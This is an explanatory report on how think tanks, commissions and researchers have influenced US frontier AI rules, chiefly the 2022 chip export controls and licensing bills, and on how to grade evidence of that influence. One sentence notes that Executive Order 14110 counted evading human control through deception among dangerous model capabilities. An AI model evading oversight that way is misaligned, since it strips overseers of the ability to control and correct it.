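# How think-tank and expert reports influence US regulation of frontier AI

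## What kinds of reports and what kinds of rules are involved?

Since about 2019, think tanks, university centres, government commissions and groups of researchers have published reports on how the United States should control advanced artificial intelligence. Many recommend keeping the most powerful computer chips, and the machines that make them, away from rivals, above all China. Others recommend supervising the companies that build the most capable AI models, by licensing or auditing them or by making them publish their safety plans. Some reports oppose such rules as costly or premature. Several American laws, orders and bills since 2021 resemble the reports' proposals, and commentators often credit the reports for them.

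### Basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a contract. The models that qualify as frontier change as the technology improves. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is far from one in 2026.

Laws need stable definitions, so drafters tend to write their own. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a presidential order on AI safety, used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.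 A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that hold what a model has learned. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers and can often remove the developer's safeguards, so a thief who takes the weights gets the product of a very expensive training run for almost nothing. Many proposals for regulating developers therefore include security rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine sets of rules and commitments and finds security measures in all but one.

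A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, which is one step of arithmetic on decimal numbers. Biden's order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. That figure is the total for a training run, although CSIS describes the unit as operations per second. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, would take about 3,200 years to reach 10^26. Ten thousand of these chips would take about 116 days, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at their rated speed.

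Such a threshold is useful because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But developers learn to get more capability out of the same computation, so a fixed number goes out of date. Some drafters set the threshold in dollars instead. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers the system to others, the bill would apply only if the operator also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

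### Two kinds of licence

Model licensing requires developers to get government approval before they train or release a model. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in September 2026 that includes such a requirement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, after which developers would need federal approval to deploy them. The requirement would apply even to American companies with only American customers.

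An export control is a rule that bars sending certain goods, software or technology to certain countries, firms or foreign nationals without government permission, called an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of these rules for commercial technology, including AI chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites licensing records published that month, which show that by 11 May Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent, but that none had shipped.

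In the chip case, the government decides who may buy the hardware, and its approval does not depend on whether any particular model is safe to release. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the government would judge the model itself, regardless of where its users were.

Export controls are easy to confuse with licensing because they can also apply to models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order on voluntary government access to frontier models before release. The order explicitly states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Ten days later, CSIS reports, the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, two models made by the AI company Anthropic. The directive restricted who could use the two models,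 but it was not a form of licensing, which the administration had declined to impose on frontier models.

Some proposals are borderline cases under the definition. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would not need approval to release a model, however. The American AI Security Act comes much closer to a licence. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before release, and would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing it. They could release the model anyway if the government missed its 30-day deadline, which could be extended once by another 30 days.

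### Who writes the reports

RAND is a research organisation that does much of its work for government. It grew out of a US Air Force project after the Second World War and still runs research centres funded by the Defense Department. Government clients can ask it to study specific questions and give it access to information that outsiders lack. RAND also publishes work funded by private foundations, including a 2024 study of how AI developers could protect their model weights from theft.

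The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in 2019, but its staff write mainly for officials and seldom for other academics. Some of its advice is openly tactical. In the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), CSET analyst Owen Daniels suggested that Democrats might do well to align their AI proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March.

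The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is an independent think tank in Washington. Two former defence officials, Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell, founded it in 2007 to work on defence and foreign policy. It is not affiliated with a university and gets its funding from foundations, companies and governments.

A government commission has a different standing because officials have asked for its advice. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence authorisation act for 2019. Members of Congress and two cabinet secretaries chose its 15 commissioners, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. States also commission advice, on a smaller scale. Governor Gavin Newsom of California commissioned a report on frontier AI in 2024 after he vetoed a bill on the subject.

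Advocacy groups start with a policy they want and campaign for it. In December 2026, a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. The line between advocacy and research is not always clear. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute has the name of a research body, but the Associated Press says it supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers. On the other side of the debate, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has published work against licensing.

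Academics and company staff sometimes write reports together. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, had authors from universities, research institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Company authors know how frontier models are built and tested, but their employers have a commercial stake in the resulting rules.

### Who can act on them

Congress has the most power to regulate AI but acts least often. No federal statute requires developers to get approval before training or releasing a model, so a general licensing system would need a new statute. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), and Democrats will have 56 seats when they take control in January 2027. The president can also veto bills that pass. To avoid having to pass a separate bill, members often attach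 their proposals to the defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Supporters of new chip controls are attempting this in December 2026.

The White House can move faster by issuing executive orders that instruct federal agencies, but a later president can cancel them just as fast. Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 order soon after he returned to office, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

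The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already has authority from Congress to tighten chip controls, either by writing a rule or by adding a company to the Entity List, its register of firms that need a licence to receive American goods. In November 2026 Commerce did both within eight days. Reports about chips therefore have a practical advantage over reports about licensing, since their writers may need to persuade only a few officials. Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models under agreements with their developers.

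States cannot run export controls, but they can regulate developers, and California, New York and Illinois have approved frontier AI laws. Congress could override these laws with federal law, which is called preemption. Much of the argument over federal bills is about whether they should allow states to set stricter requirements than the federal ones.

### Four routes into government

The most direct route is commissioned advice, which the government requests and often pays for, as with the NSCAI, the California report and much of RAND's work. An official who commissions a report is likely to read it, but no one has to adopt its recommendations.

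Congressional committees also invite experts to testify. Witnesses submit a written statement and answer questions in public. Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, testified about AI before a Senate committee in March 2023. Because committees choose their witnesses, an invitation is evidence that someone in Congress wanted a view on the record, and weaker evidence that the view changed anyone's mind.

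The third route is help with drafting. Outsiders supply the text of a bill or comment on it before its sponsors introduce it. Most of these exchanges happen in private. Anthropic published a policy framework in June 2026 and later that year gave members of Congress a draft bill that put the framework into legal language, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes. Congressional offices often ask for such help. When three House members released the outline of their SAFE AI Act in November 2026, one of them, Don Beyer, said they were still seeking input on the text from "experts and safety leaders", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

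Lastly, authors take government jobs and bring their ideas with them. Matheny served on the NSCAI while he was CSET's founding director, joined the White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security, and left to lead RAND in 2022. Opponents of licensing have also joined the government. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticised California's 2024 bill, joined the White House science office in 2025 and worked on Trump's AI Action Plan.

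A hearing leaves a transcript and a commission leaves a statute, but a phone call about draft wording usually leaves no record. The available records affect whether influence can be classed as documented, probable or not shown.

### Main events, 2021 to 2026

CSIS covers most of the state laws and White House actions from September 2024 to June 2026, and Lau and colleagues cover most of the events of November 2026.

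- **March 2021:** The NSCAI publishes its final report.
- **October 2022:** BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment.
- **July 2023:** Anderljung and colleagues publish *Frontier AI Regulation*.
- **17 October 2023:** BIS tightens the chip controls.
- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **September 2024:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047, California's first frontier AI bill.
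- **December 2024:** Senators introduce a bill *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* in the Commerce Department.
- **January 2025:** BIS issues a worldwide licensing rule for AI chips and some model weights.
- **January 2025:** Trump rescinds Biden's order.
- **May 2025:** Commerce abandons the worldwide rule.
- **June 2025:** Newsom's experts publish the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.
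- **July 2025:** The Senate drops a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- **July 2025:** The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks.
- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act.
- **December 2025:** Trump signs an order against state AI laws.
- **December 2025:** The administration agrees to H200 sales to approved Chinese buyers.
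- **March 2026:** The White House asks Congress for a light federal law that preempts state ones.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic restricts the release of Mythos because of its skill at finding software flaws.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs the order on voluntary access to models before release.
- **12 June 2026:** The government restricts foreign access to Mythos and Fable.
- **23 July 2026:** House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, the latter dated by Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
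- **23 September 2026:** Sanders and Casar unveil the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.
- **September 2026:** Heads of leading AI companies sign a voluntary safety accord with Trump.
- **3 November 2026:** Democrats win both houses of Congress.
- **10 November 2026:** Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduce the American AI Security Act.
- **16 November 2026:** Commerce moves to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips abroad.
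- **19 November 2026:** Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer release the outline of the SAFE AI Act.
- **30 November 2026:** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines a frontier AI law, as reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.
- **Early December 2026:** Congress considers adding parts of four chip bills (AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security, MATCH and BLADE) to the defence bill.
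- **Early December 2026:** Sanders says he will revive his bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

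## How can anyone tell whether a report changed a policy?

Comparing a report's proposals with a later rule is a sensible way to find cases worth examining, but a match alone is weak evidence that the rule's drafters relied on the report.

### Why resemblance proves little

The same event often prompts both a report and a rule. If a think tank called for government testing of frontier models in May 2026 and a member of Congress introduced a testing bill in July, both might have been reacting to the restricted release of Mythos in April. AI policy experts also attend the same meetings and read the same papers, so several groups can arrive at the same proposal within a few months of each other.

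The report may also come after the decision. An agency can work on a rule for months before it publishes anything, and its officials talk to outside experts during that time. An analyst who hears what the agency is planning can recommend it in print before the rule appears. Other analysts have recently left government and are writing up ideas they worked on there. In both cases the report has the earlier publication date, even though the idea began inside the government.

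Officials sometimes cite a report to defend a choice they have already made, so a citation in a rule or a speech doesn't show whether the official read the report before or after deciding. The National Research Council's review of scholarship, *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), quotes the policy scholar William Gormley, who argues that officials who use scientific information are more likely to be reinforcing an opinion they already hold than adopting a new one. The Council agreed but still saw some value in the practice, because opponents find it harder to ignore an argument based on evidence.

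Even if a report reached the right people in time, someone else might have supplied the same idea. On Think Tanks, a website about policy research institutes, complains that people who measure influence rarely consider what would have happened without the study. Institutes have little incentive to do so, since a reputation for influence helps them raise money. Donald Abelson, a political scientist at the University of Western Ontario, concluded that think tanks have less influence than their news coverage suggests, although their directors tend to claim a great deal of it for their own institutes. Some claims of influence remain contested, such as those about RAND's part in Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

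### Direct use and slow effects

Carol Weiss, an American sociologist, distinguished several ways officials use research. In what she called instrumental use, officials apply a finding directly to a decision. For example, an official who needs a compute threshold might find a figure in a report and write it into a rule.

In conceptual use, research changes how officials understand a problem, or which solutions they think of, without settling any particular decision. This is slower and harder to see than direct use. An official who has read for years that chips are the easiest part of AI to control may turn to chip rules in a crisis without remembering where the idea came from. Carrie Conaway, who has spent her career connecting research with education policy, thinks conceptual use is probably far more common than direct use, and recommends Weiss's 1977 article on it.

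Weiss thought that research needed "an extraordinary concatenation of circumstances" to influence a decision directly. The National Research Council's review gives some exceptions, such as the use of census results to divide House seats among the states. But it also cites an estimate that programmes chosen for their proven effectiveness made up less than 0.2 per cent of non-military discretionary spending in fiscal 2011. Weiss called the slower process, in which ideas spread among officials, "enlightenment", though she did not think it was always beneficial. Ideas often lose their caveats as they spread, and some are wrong to begin with.

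Her list also includes tactical use, in which people cite research to support or attack a proposal, and imposed use, in which a law or budget rule requires officials to consult evidence. Other scholars have added ritual use, in which an organisation collects information that it does not intend to take seriously, sometimes to delay a decision. This matters particularly for commissioned reports, because a governor or committee may request one to postpone acting rather than to get advice.

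These categories are hard to apply. The National Research Council points out that researchers cannot see into officials' minds, and that officials themselves probably cannot say exactly how they used what they read. A borrowed number or definition may be visible in a draft, but a change in outlook usually leaves no trace. Any list of proven cases will therefore include too many small borrowings and too few reports that changed how officials thought about AI in general.

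### Proposals that wait for an opening

The political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation of why an old proposal can suddenly become law. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three "streams" that run largely independently. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise them in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* as the problems that compete for officials' attention, the ideas and solutions that specialists develop, and the political conditions of the moment. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, giving advocates a brief chance to bring the three together. Kingdon called these advocates "policy entrepreneurs". They spend time, energy and money persuading others that their preferred solution fits the problem of the day.

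Reports belong mainly to the stream of ideas and solutions. In passages reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, Kingdon describes a community of researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts who try out ideas on each other over lunch, in papers, at hearings and in draft bills. He compares the ideas to molecules in a "primeval soup", where they collide and combine and a few survive. Advocates introduce a proposal, amend it after hearing the reaction and introduce it again, which Kingdon calls "softening up" and which often takes years.

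In this account people usually develop a solution before the problem it ends up addressing has attracted much attention. The political scientist Paul Cairney explains in *Tips for policy success* that policymakers' attention often moves on before anyone can work out a feasible response, so the advocates who succeed are those who already have one. Even a ready proposal may fail, because most windows close before anyone can use them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016). Kingdon likened entrepreneurs to surfers waiting for a big wave, which suggests that circumstances matter more than skill. Consistent with this, *When Is Science Used in Science Policy* (2019) lists, among the more important factors in the use of National Research Council reports, how their timing fitted political agendas and who had requested them.

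If Kingdon is right, a gap of several years between a report and a law is not evidence against the report's influence. Congress may act in a particular month because of an event, but take the content of the law from a report that had been available for years. His account also makes credit harder to assign, because a proposal that has circulated and been merged with others may combine the work of a dozen authors.

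The theory can also fit almost any law in retrospect, because some event and some advocate with a plan precede nearly every law. DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge complaints that scholars have applied it loosely and defined its terms inconsistently. It helps researchers decide where to look for influence, but a plausible story about a policy window doesn't show that officials used a report.

### What government documents cite

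Some researchers have looked for influence across many documents instead of in individual cases. In *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026) used Overton, a database of documents written mainly by or for policymakers. They traced citations among about 2 million American documents from January 1998 to September 2021, produced by 231 think tanks and 105 federal, state and city bodies. They also traced nearly a million citations from these documents to scientific publications.

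To see where government gets its information, one study examined 81,163 citations by government bodies to policy documents from think tanks, other government bodies, and intergovernmental organisations such as the World Bank. In 32,219 of these citations, the cited document referred to at least one scientific publication. Think tanks were the most common source in this group, especially for Congress, where they received close to 58 per cent of the citations. In the other 48,944, government bodies mostly cited each other.

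Kim and colleagues call think tanks the dominant suppliers of science-based policy knowledge to government. The claim applies to about 40 per cent of the citations they counted, those to documents with at least one scientific reference. They did not check whether the documents described the science accurately.

Party control affected which think tanks congressional committees cited. The researchers compared years of Democratic and Republican control, adjusting for subject and for trends over time. When Democrats ran the House, the odds that a committee document cited a left-leaning think tank were about 51 per cent higher than under Republicans, and the odds that it cited a right-leaning one were about 20 per cent lower. In the Senate, Democratic control raised the odds for left-leaning think tanks by about 38 per cent but made no statistically clear difference for right-leaning ones. The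 paper describes committees in both chambers as favouring their own side, but its estimates show Republicans favouring right-leaning think tanks only in the House.

The researchers also sorted think tanks by ideology, based on their positions on bills, their membership in a conservative network and their mission statements. They classed RAND, CNAS and CSIS as non-ideological and R Street as right-leaning. Party control made no clear difference to how often committees cited the non-ideological group, so a report from RAND or CNAS may be more likely to be useful to both parties than one from an institute with a known allegiance.

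Think tanks seldom cited work from the other side. In 51,704 citations between think tanks, left-leaning institutes cited each other roughly ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, while right-leaning institutes cited each other more than twice as often as they cited left-leaning ones. The divide grew over the two decades, mainly because left-leaning institutes increasingly cited their own side. It was weaker in documents that used science, but largely because of citations to non-ideological organisations such as RAND, so there was not necessarily more exchange between left and right.

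For frontier AI, the study is useful mainly as background. Its data end 13 months before the first big chip controls of October 2022 and cover none of the frontier AI laws. The data include every subject from health to sport, with no separate results for AI. The study's definition of a think tank excludes temporary commissions, which would rule out the NSCAI, and its list of institutes omits CSET.

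A more basic problem is that citations don't measure influence. An official may cite a report to disagree with it, or to support a decision already made. Kim and colleagues note that influence can also come through job changes, lobbying, media coverage and private briefings, all of which their method misses. An agency that copies a paragraph from an outside draft has no obligation to cite the author.

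Another approach is to measure policy changes directly. *Think Tanks*, a statistical study hosted by the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute, compared American states over time. It found that free-market think tanks had moved several of the economic policies they targeted in their preferred direction, but that lobby groups had a far larger effect. This method works only when many governments make similar decisions. One federal agency issues chip controls and only a few states have frontier AI laws, so evidence about influence on AI policy has to come mostly from individual cases.

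### Three grades of evidence

Each case gets one of three grades for the strength of its evidence. Influence is documented if drafts or records show it, or if participants say it happened. It is probable if the policy contains a distinctive idea from the report, the timing fits, and there is a known route by which the idea could have reached policymakers. It is not shown if the only evidence is that the report and the policy are similar.

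The most reliable participants are people who worked on the decision and can say what they took from the report. Authors may also have taken part, for example by supplying text, and their accounts count if they describe what happened in some detail. A general claim that a report "shaped" a law does not count, because institutes readily credit themselves.

A distinctive idea is one that few other people were proposing at the time, such as an unusual number or combination of requirements. "Test dangerous models" is too common to trace to any one author. The timing fits if officials could have seen the work before they settled the provision, which may be months before the provision was published. A known route means some evidence that the idea could have reached them through a commission, testimony, help with drafting, or an author who took a government job. The fact that such contacts are common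 in Washington is not enough.

The grades apply to individual provisions, because a law may take its definition of a frontier model from one report and its penalties from no identifiable source. They measure how strong the evidence of influence is, not how strong the influence was. There may be a public record of officials borrowing a minor definition from one report, while the only evidence for another that changed their whole outlook is its similarity to the law. A grade of "Not shown" therefore does not rule out influence.

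Reports against regulation have to meet the same standard. Most bills fail anyway, so the defeat of a licensing bill doesn't establish that an institute opposing it helped defeat it. The institute also needs evidence such as a veto message that adopts its argument or a legislator who cites its work to explain a vote.

In an invented example, the Larkfield Institute publishes a report in February recommending that frontier developers test how well they protect their model weights. In July, thieves steal the weights of a well-known model, and in November the Commerce Department issues a rule requiring such tests. The rule does what Larkfield recommended, but after the theft almost anyone might have suggested it. Without further evidence, we can't tell whether the report influenced the rule.

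Suppose instead that Larkfield had recommended a more specific measure, a surprise drill every nine months in which outsiders try to steal the weights, after which the developer has 45 days to fix any weakness before reporting the results. The November rule contains the same drill with the same two figures, and nobody else had published that combination. An official calendar shows that the report's author briefed the rule's drafters in August. In this case Larkfield probably influenced the rule, although Larkfield and the department may both have taken the scheme from a security firm's unpublished manual.

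Larkfield's influence would be documented if a margin note in a draft of the rule, or a statement from the official who chose the two figures, attributed them to Larkfield. Either would show that Larkfield influenced the design of the drill, but not that it influenced the decision to have a rule at all. If emails showed that the Commerce Secretary had ordered new security rules the morning after the theft, the theft would explain why the department acted and the report would explain part of what it did. In Weiss's terms, the officials would have made direct use of the report, and in Kingdon's, Larkfield would have had a proposal ready when the policy window opened.

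The records might also show that the "probable" grade is wrong. If a January email showed a Commerce official describing the drill, including the nine months and the 45 days, to Larkfield's author, it would mean the author had copied the department's plan.

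## Did research on the chip supply chain lead to the export controls of 2022?

On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. CSET had been publishing papers on such controls since December 2019, and the NSCAI adopted much the same proposals in its final report of March 2021. Both wanted strict controls on the machines but advised against broad controls on the chips, which became the best-known part of the rule.

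### Why the machines matter

Saif Khan, a research fellow with a background in physics and intellectual property law, did most of CSET's work on chips. His argument began with the cost of computing. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019), he estimated that training a leading AI system could cost tens of millions of dollars on specialised AI chips and orders of magnitude more on less advanced ones.

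Chip factories, called fabs, rely on equipment from very few suppliers. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Khan's colleague Carrick Flynn (2020) put the American share of the equipment market at 47 per cent, the Japanese share at 30 and the Dutch share at 17. Even fewer firms made photolithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, made the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed for the most advanced chips, and each machine cost more than $100 million. Only ASML and Japan's Nikon made the next most advanced kind, argon fluoride (ArF) immersion machines.

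Engineers label generations of chip manufacturing in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. In 2019 China's most advanced fabs could make 14 nm chips, but only with foreign machines. A Chinese company was developing its own 90 nm lithography tools, and Khan found little evidence that they were reliable. He thought China would very probably fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade, mainly because its engineers lacked know-how that comes from doing the work. Without imported tools, Chinese fabs would eventually fall back to 90 nm at best, while leading AI chips typically used 16 nm or smaller.

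The aim was to keep China buying foreign chips. As long as China depended on imports, the United States and its allies could refuse to supply chips for nuclear weapons design or mass surveillance while selling them for ordinary business. The order of the controls therefore mattered. Flynn warned that if the United States cut off AI chips while China could still buy chipmaking machines, Chinese firms would have a reason to make their own chips and the equipment to produce them. His example was the TaihuLight supercomputer. After export controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for it, the builders used a Chinese design, and TaihuLight was the world's fastest computer for two years.

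### What CSET and the commission recommended

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) set out a fuller plan. Licensing officers typically approved applications to sell controlled tools to China. Khan proposed that they presume denial whenever the buyer was a Chinese fab, though governments could exempt fabs in China owned by American or allied firms.

Khan compared several cut-off points. Denying China the tools to make chips at 45 nm and below would leave it making chips about 25 times as costly as the latest 5 nm ones. A cut-off at 16 nm would leave it with chips only about five times as costly, but China had very little capacity below 16 nm and was making no comprehensive effort to develop the tools. He called 45 nm the boldest option and thought controls at 28 or 16 nm would stay effective for longer.

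His plan depended on allies, since either all the countries that made a given tool should control it or none should. Otherwise Chinese fabs would buy from suppliers in countries without controls, and the American industry would decline.

Khan advised the allies to "broadly permit chip exports to China for peaceful, commercial uses" but refuse sales to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and anyone working with the military. He considered broad chip controls much riskier than tool controls. Private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, which helped fund the industry's lead, while the Chinese state gave its own chip industry about $15 billion a year. He also proposed vetting large purchases of cloud computing, because Chinese customers could otherwise rent chips they could not buy.

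The NSCAI published similar advice two months later. *Technology Protection*, a chapter of its final report, asked the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt "presumptive denial" for sales of EUV and ArF immersion machines to China. The accompanying plan, *Blueprint for Action* (2021), linked this to a goal of staying two generations ahead of China. It warned that "sweeping controls on general-use semiconductors" would probably substantially damage American industry. For the most powerful AI chips, the NSCAI proposed only that sellers report their Chinese sales every quarter and certify that buyers would not use the chips for human rights abuses.

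The commission's recommendations resemble Khan's down to small details. Both texts list the same components to control: resist processing tools, then the "light sources, mirrors, and laser amplifiers" inside EUV machines. Both also suggest targeting atomic layer etching tools, in partnership with Japan and Britain. Matheny belonged to both CSET and the commission, and Flynn had thanked him and Khan for their comments on the 2020 paper. CSET therefore probably influenced the commission's chip recommendations, though the same industry experts may have advised both.

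### What the rule did

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), has separate provisions for advanced chips, supercomputers and chip manufacturing.

A chip needed an export licence for China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then widely used to train large models, met both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its link to other chips runs at 600 gigabytes a second. Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

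The supercomputer provision applied to machines capable of 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, in a space of 41,600 cubic feet. The manufacturing provision applied to fabs in China that made any of the following:

- logic chips, which do calculations, at 16 or 14 nm or below, or with the newer three-dimensional transistors
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, at 18 nm or below
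- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more

BIS would presume denial of license applications for Chinese-owned fabs and review those for foreign-owned fabs case by case. American citizens, residents and companies also needed permission to support advanced Chinese fabs. Wilse-Samson explains in *High Technology Competition* that the rule also covered some foreign-made products that used American technology.

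| Subject | What the reports recommended | What the rule did |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for Chinese-owned fabs | Khan and NSCAI: presume denial for key machines | Presumed denial for fabs past the thresholds |
| Foreign-owned fabs in China | Khan: exempt them, on conditions | Considered applications case by case |
| Allies | Khan and NSCAI: act with the Netherlands and Japan | Acted alone |
| AI chips for commercial buyers | Khan: broadly permit; NSCAI: certify and report sales | Required a licence for every buyer in China |
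| Supercomputers | Khan: refuse chips to supercomputing centres | Required a licence for items used in large machines |
| Chips made abroad | Khan: use American law sparingly, if allies won't cooperate | Extended American law to advanced chips made abroad |
| Cloud computing | Khan: vet large purchases | No provision |

The manufacturing provisions match Khan's recommendations most closely. BIS used one of the cut-offs he had favoured and, like him, treated foreign-owned fabs more leniently. But it ignored his condition about allies. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* estimates that China would probably have needed decades to replace the American equipment alone, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The US government had to negotiate with both countries after the rule took effect.

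The chip provisions went against the advice of Flynn and Khan. The United States had previously restricted chips based on who would use them and for what. Allen (2023), in a CSIS report on how allies saw the controls, describes the end of that approach as one of the rule's main breaks with nearly three decades of policy. Flynn's objection to chip controls was partly about timing, and BIS addressed some of that objection by restricting chipmaking tools on the same day. But Khan wanted civilian chip sales to continue even after the tool controls had succeeded.

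### The case for and against the controls

Opponents of the controls argue that they cost American firms revenue. The trade economist Chad Bown (2021) blamed the worldwide chip shortage partly on the restrictive trade policy the Trump administration adopted on security grounds in 2018. Khan thought toolmakers would lose little in the long run, because the chip factories that China couldn't build would go up elsewhere and need the same machines.

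Toolmakers sold more to China after the 2022 controls. According to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025), a congressional committee found that China provided 36 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2024 and as much as 44 per cent of Tokyo Electron's. Khan's figures from 2019 were 15 and 18 per cent. ARY News's *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* reported that Chinese chipmakers legally bought $38 billion of equipment from five leading suppliers in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. These sales weaken the claim that the controls ruined the toolmakers, but they suggest that the controls left large gaps. The committee found that differences between American, Dutch and Japanese rules had let foreign suppliers serve some Chinese firms that American suppliers could not.

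Chip designers have a stronger complaint. *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, cites a $5.5 billion loss that Nvidia reported after new restrictions on the H20, a chip it had designed to satisfy the earlier rules. ITIF argues that the American market is too small to pay for the next generation of chips. The loss was real, but it came from a restriction imposed after the 2022 controls, and by itself it doesn't show that Nvidia cut its research.

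Another objection is that the controls push China to replace American products. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* claims that broad, unilateral restrictions have "turbocharged" China's efforts to do without American tools, because its chipmakers no longer trust American suppliers. In testimony to a House committee, Oxman (2026) cited a Bloomberg report from December 2025 that China was preparing up to $70 billion in incentives for its chip industry. But the Chinese government had made self-sufficiency in chips a goal well before 2022, and Khan called its subsidies unprecedented in January 2021. It is hard to tell how much of the later spending was a response to the controls.

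Supporters of the controls reply that money hasn't closed the gap. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* describes China's production of AI chips as "severely constrained" and its chips as at least a generation behind. The group wants a complete ban on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, so it has an interest in showing that the existing controls work.

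Some supporters of the controls now put more weight on chipmaking equipment, as CSET originally did. Dean Ball (2025), a former White House adviser, told a House committee that the controls on this equipment had large gaps. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, argued that the United States and its allies had to deny China both advanced chips and the means to make them.

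The effect on Chinese AI is the least certain. The first year of the controls is a poor test, because Nvidia could comply by slowing the link between its chips without reducing their processing speed. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* cites BIS's judgement that the modified chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS closed this loophole in October 2023, but later administrations kept changing the rules, most obviously by deciding in December 2025 to allow H200 sales. CNAS (2025) forecast that the American lead in AI would widen as the controls took hold, if current trends continued. There is still no good measure of how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls.

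### From CSET to the White House

Several people from CSET had joined the White House before BIS issued the rule. Matheny worked there from March 2021 to July 2022. He left three months before the rule appeared, but officials may already have been working on it. Tarun Chhabra became senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council in early 2021 and still held the post in October 2022. He had co-written a 2020 CSET report on working with allies on AI. Ben Buchanan, who had led CSET's research on AI and cybersecurity, also joined the White House in 2021. Khan later joined the council's staff, but his move is relevant to the rule only if he arrived before officials settled its terms.

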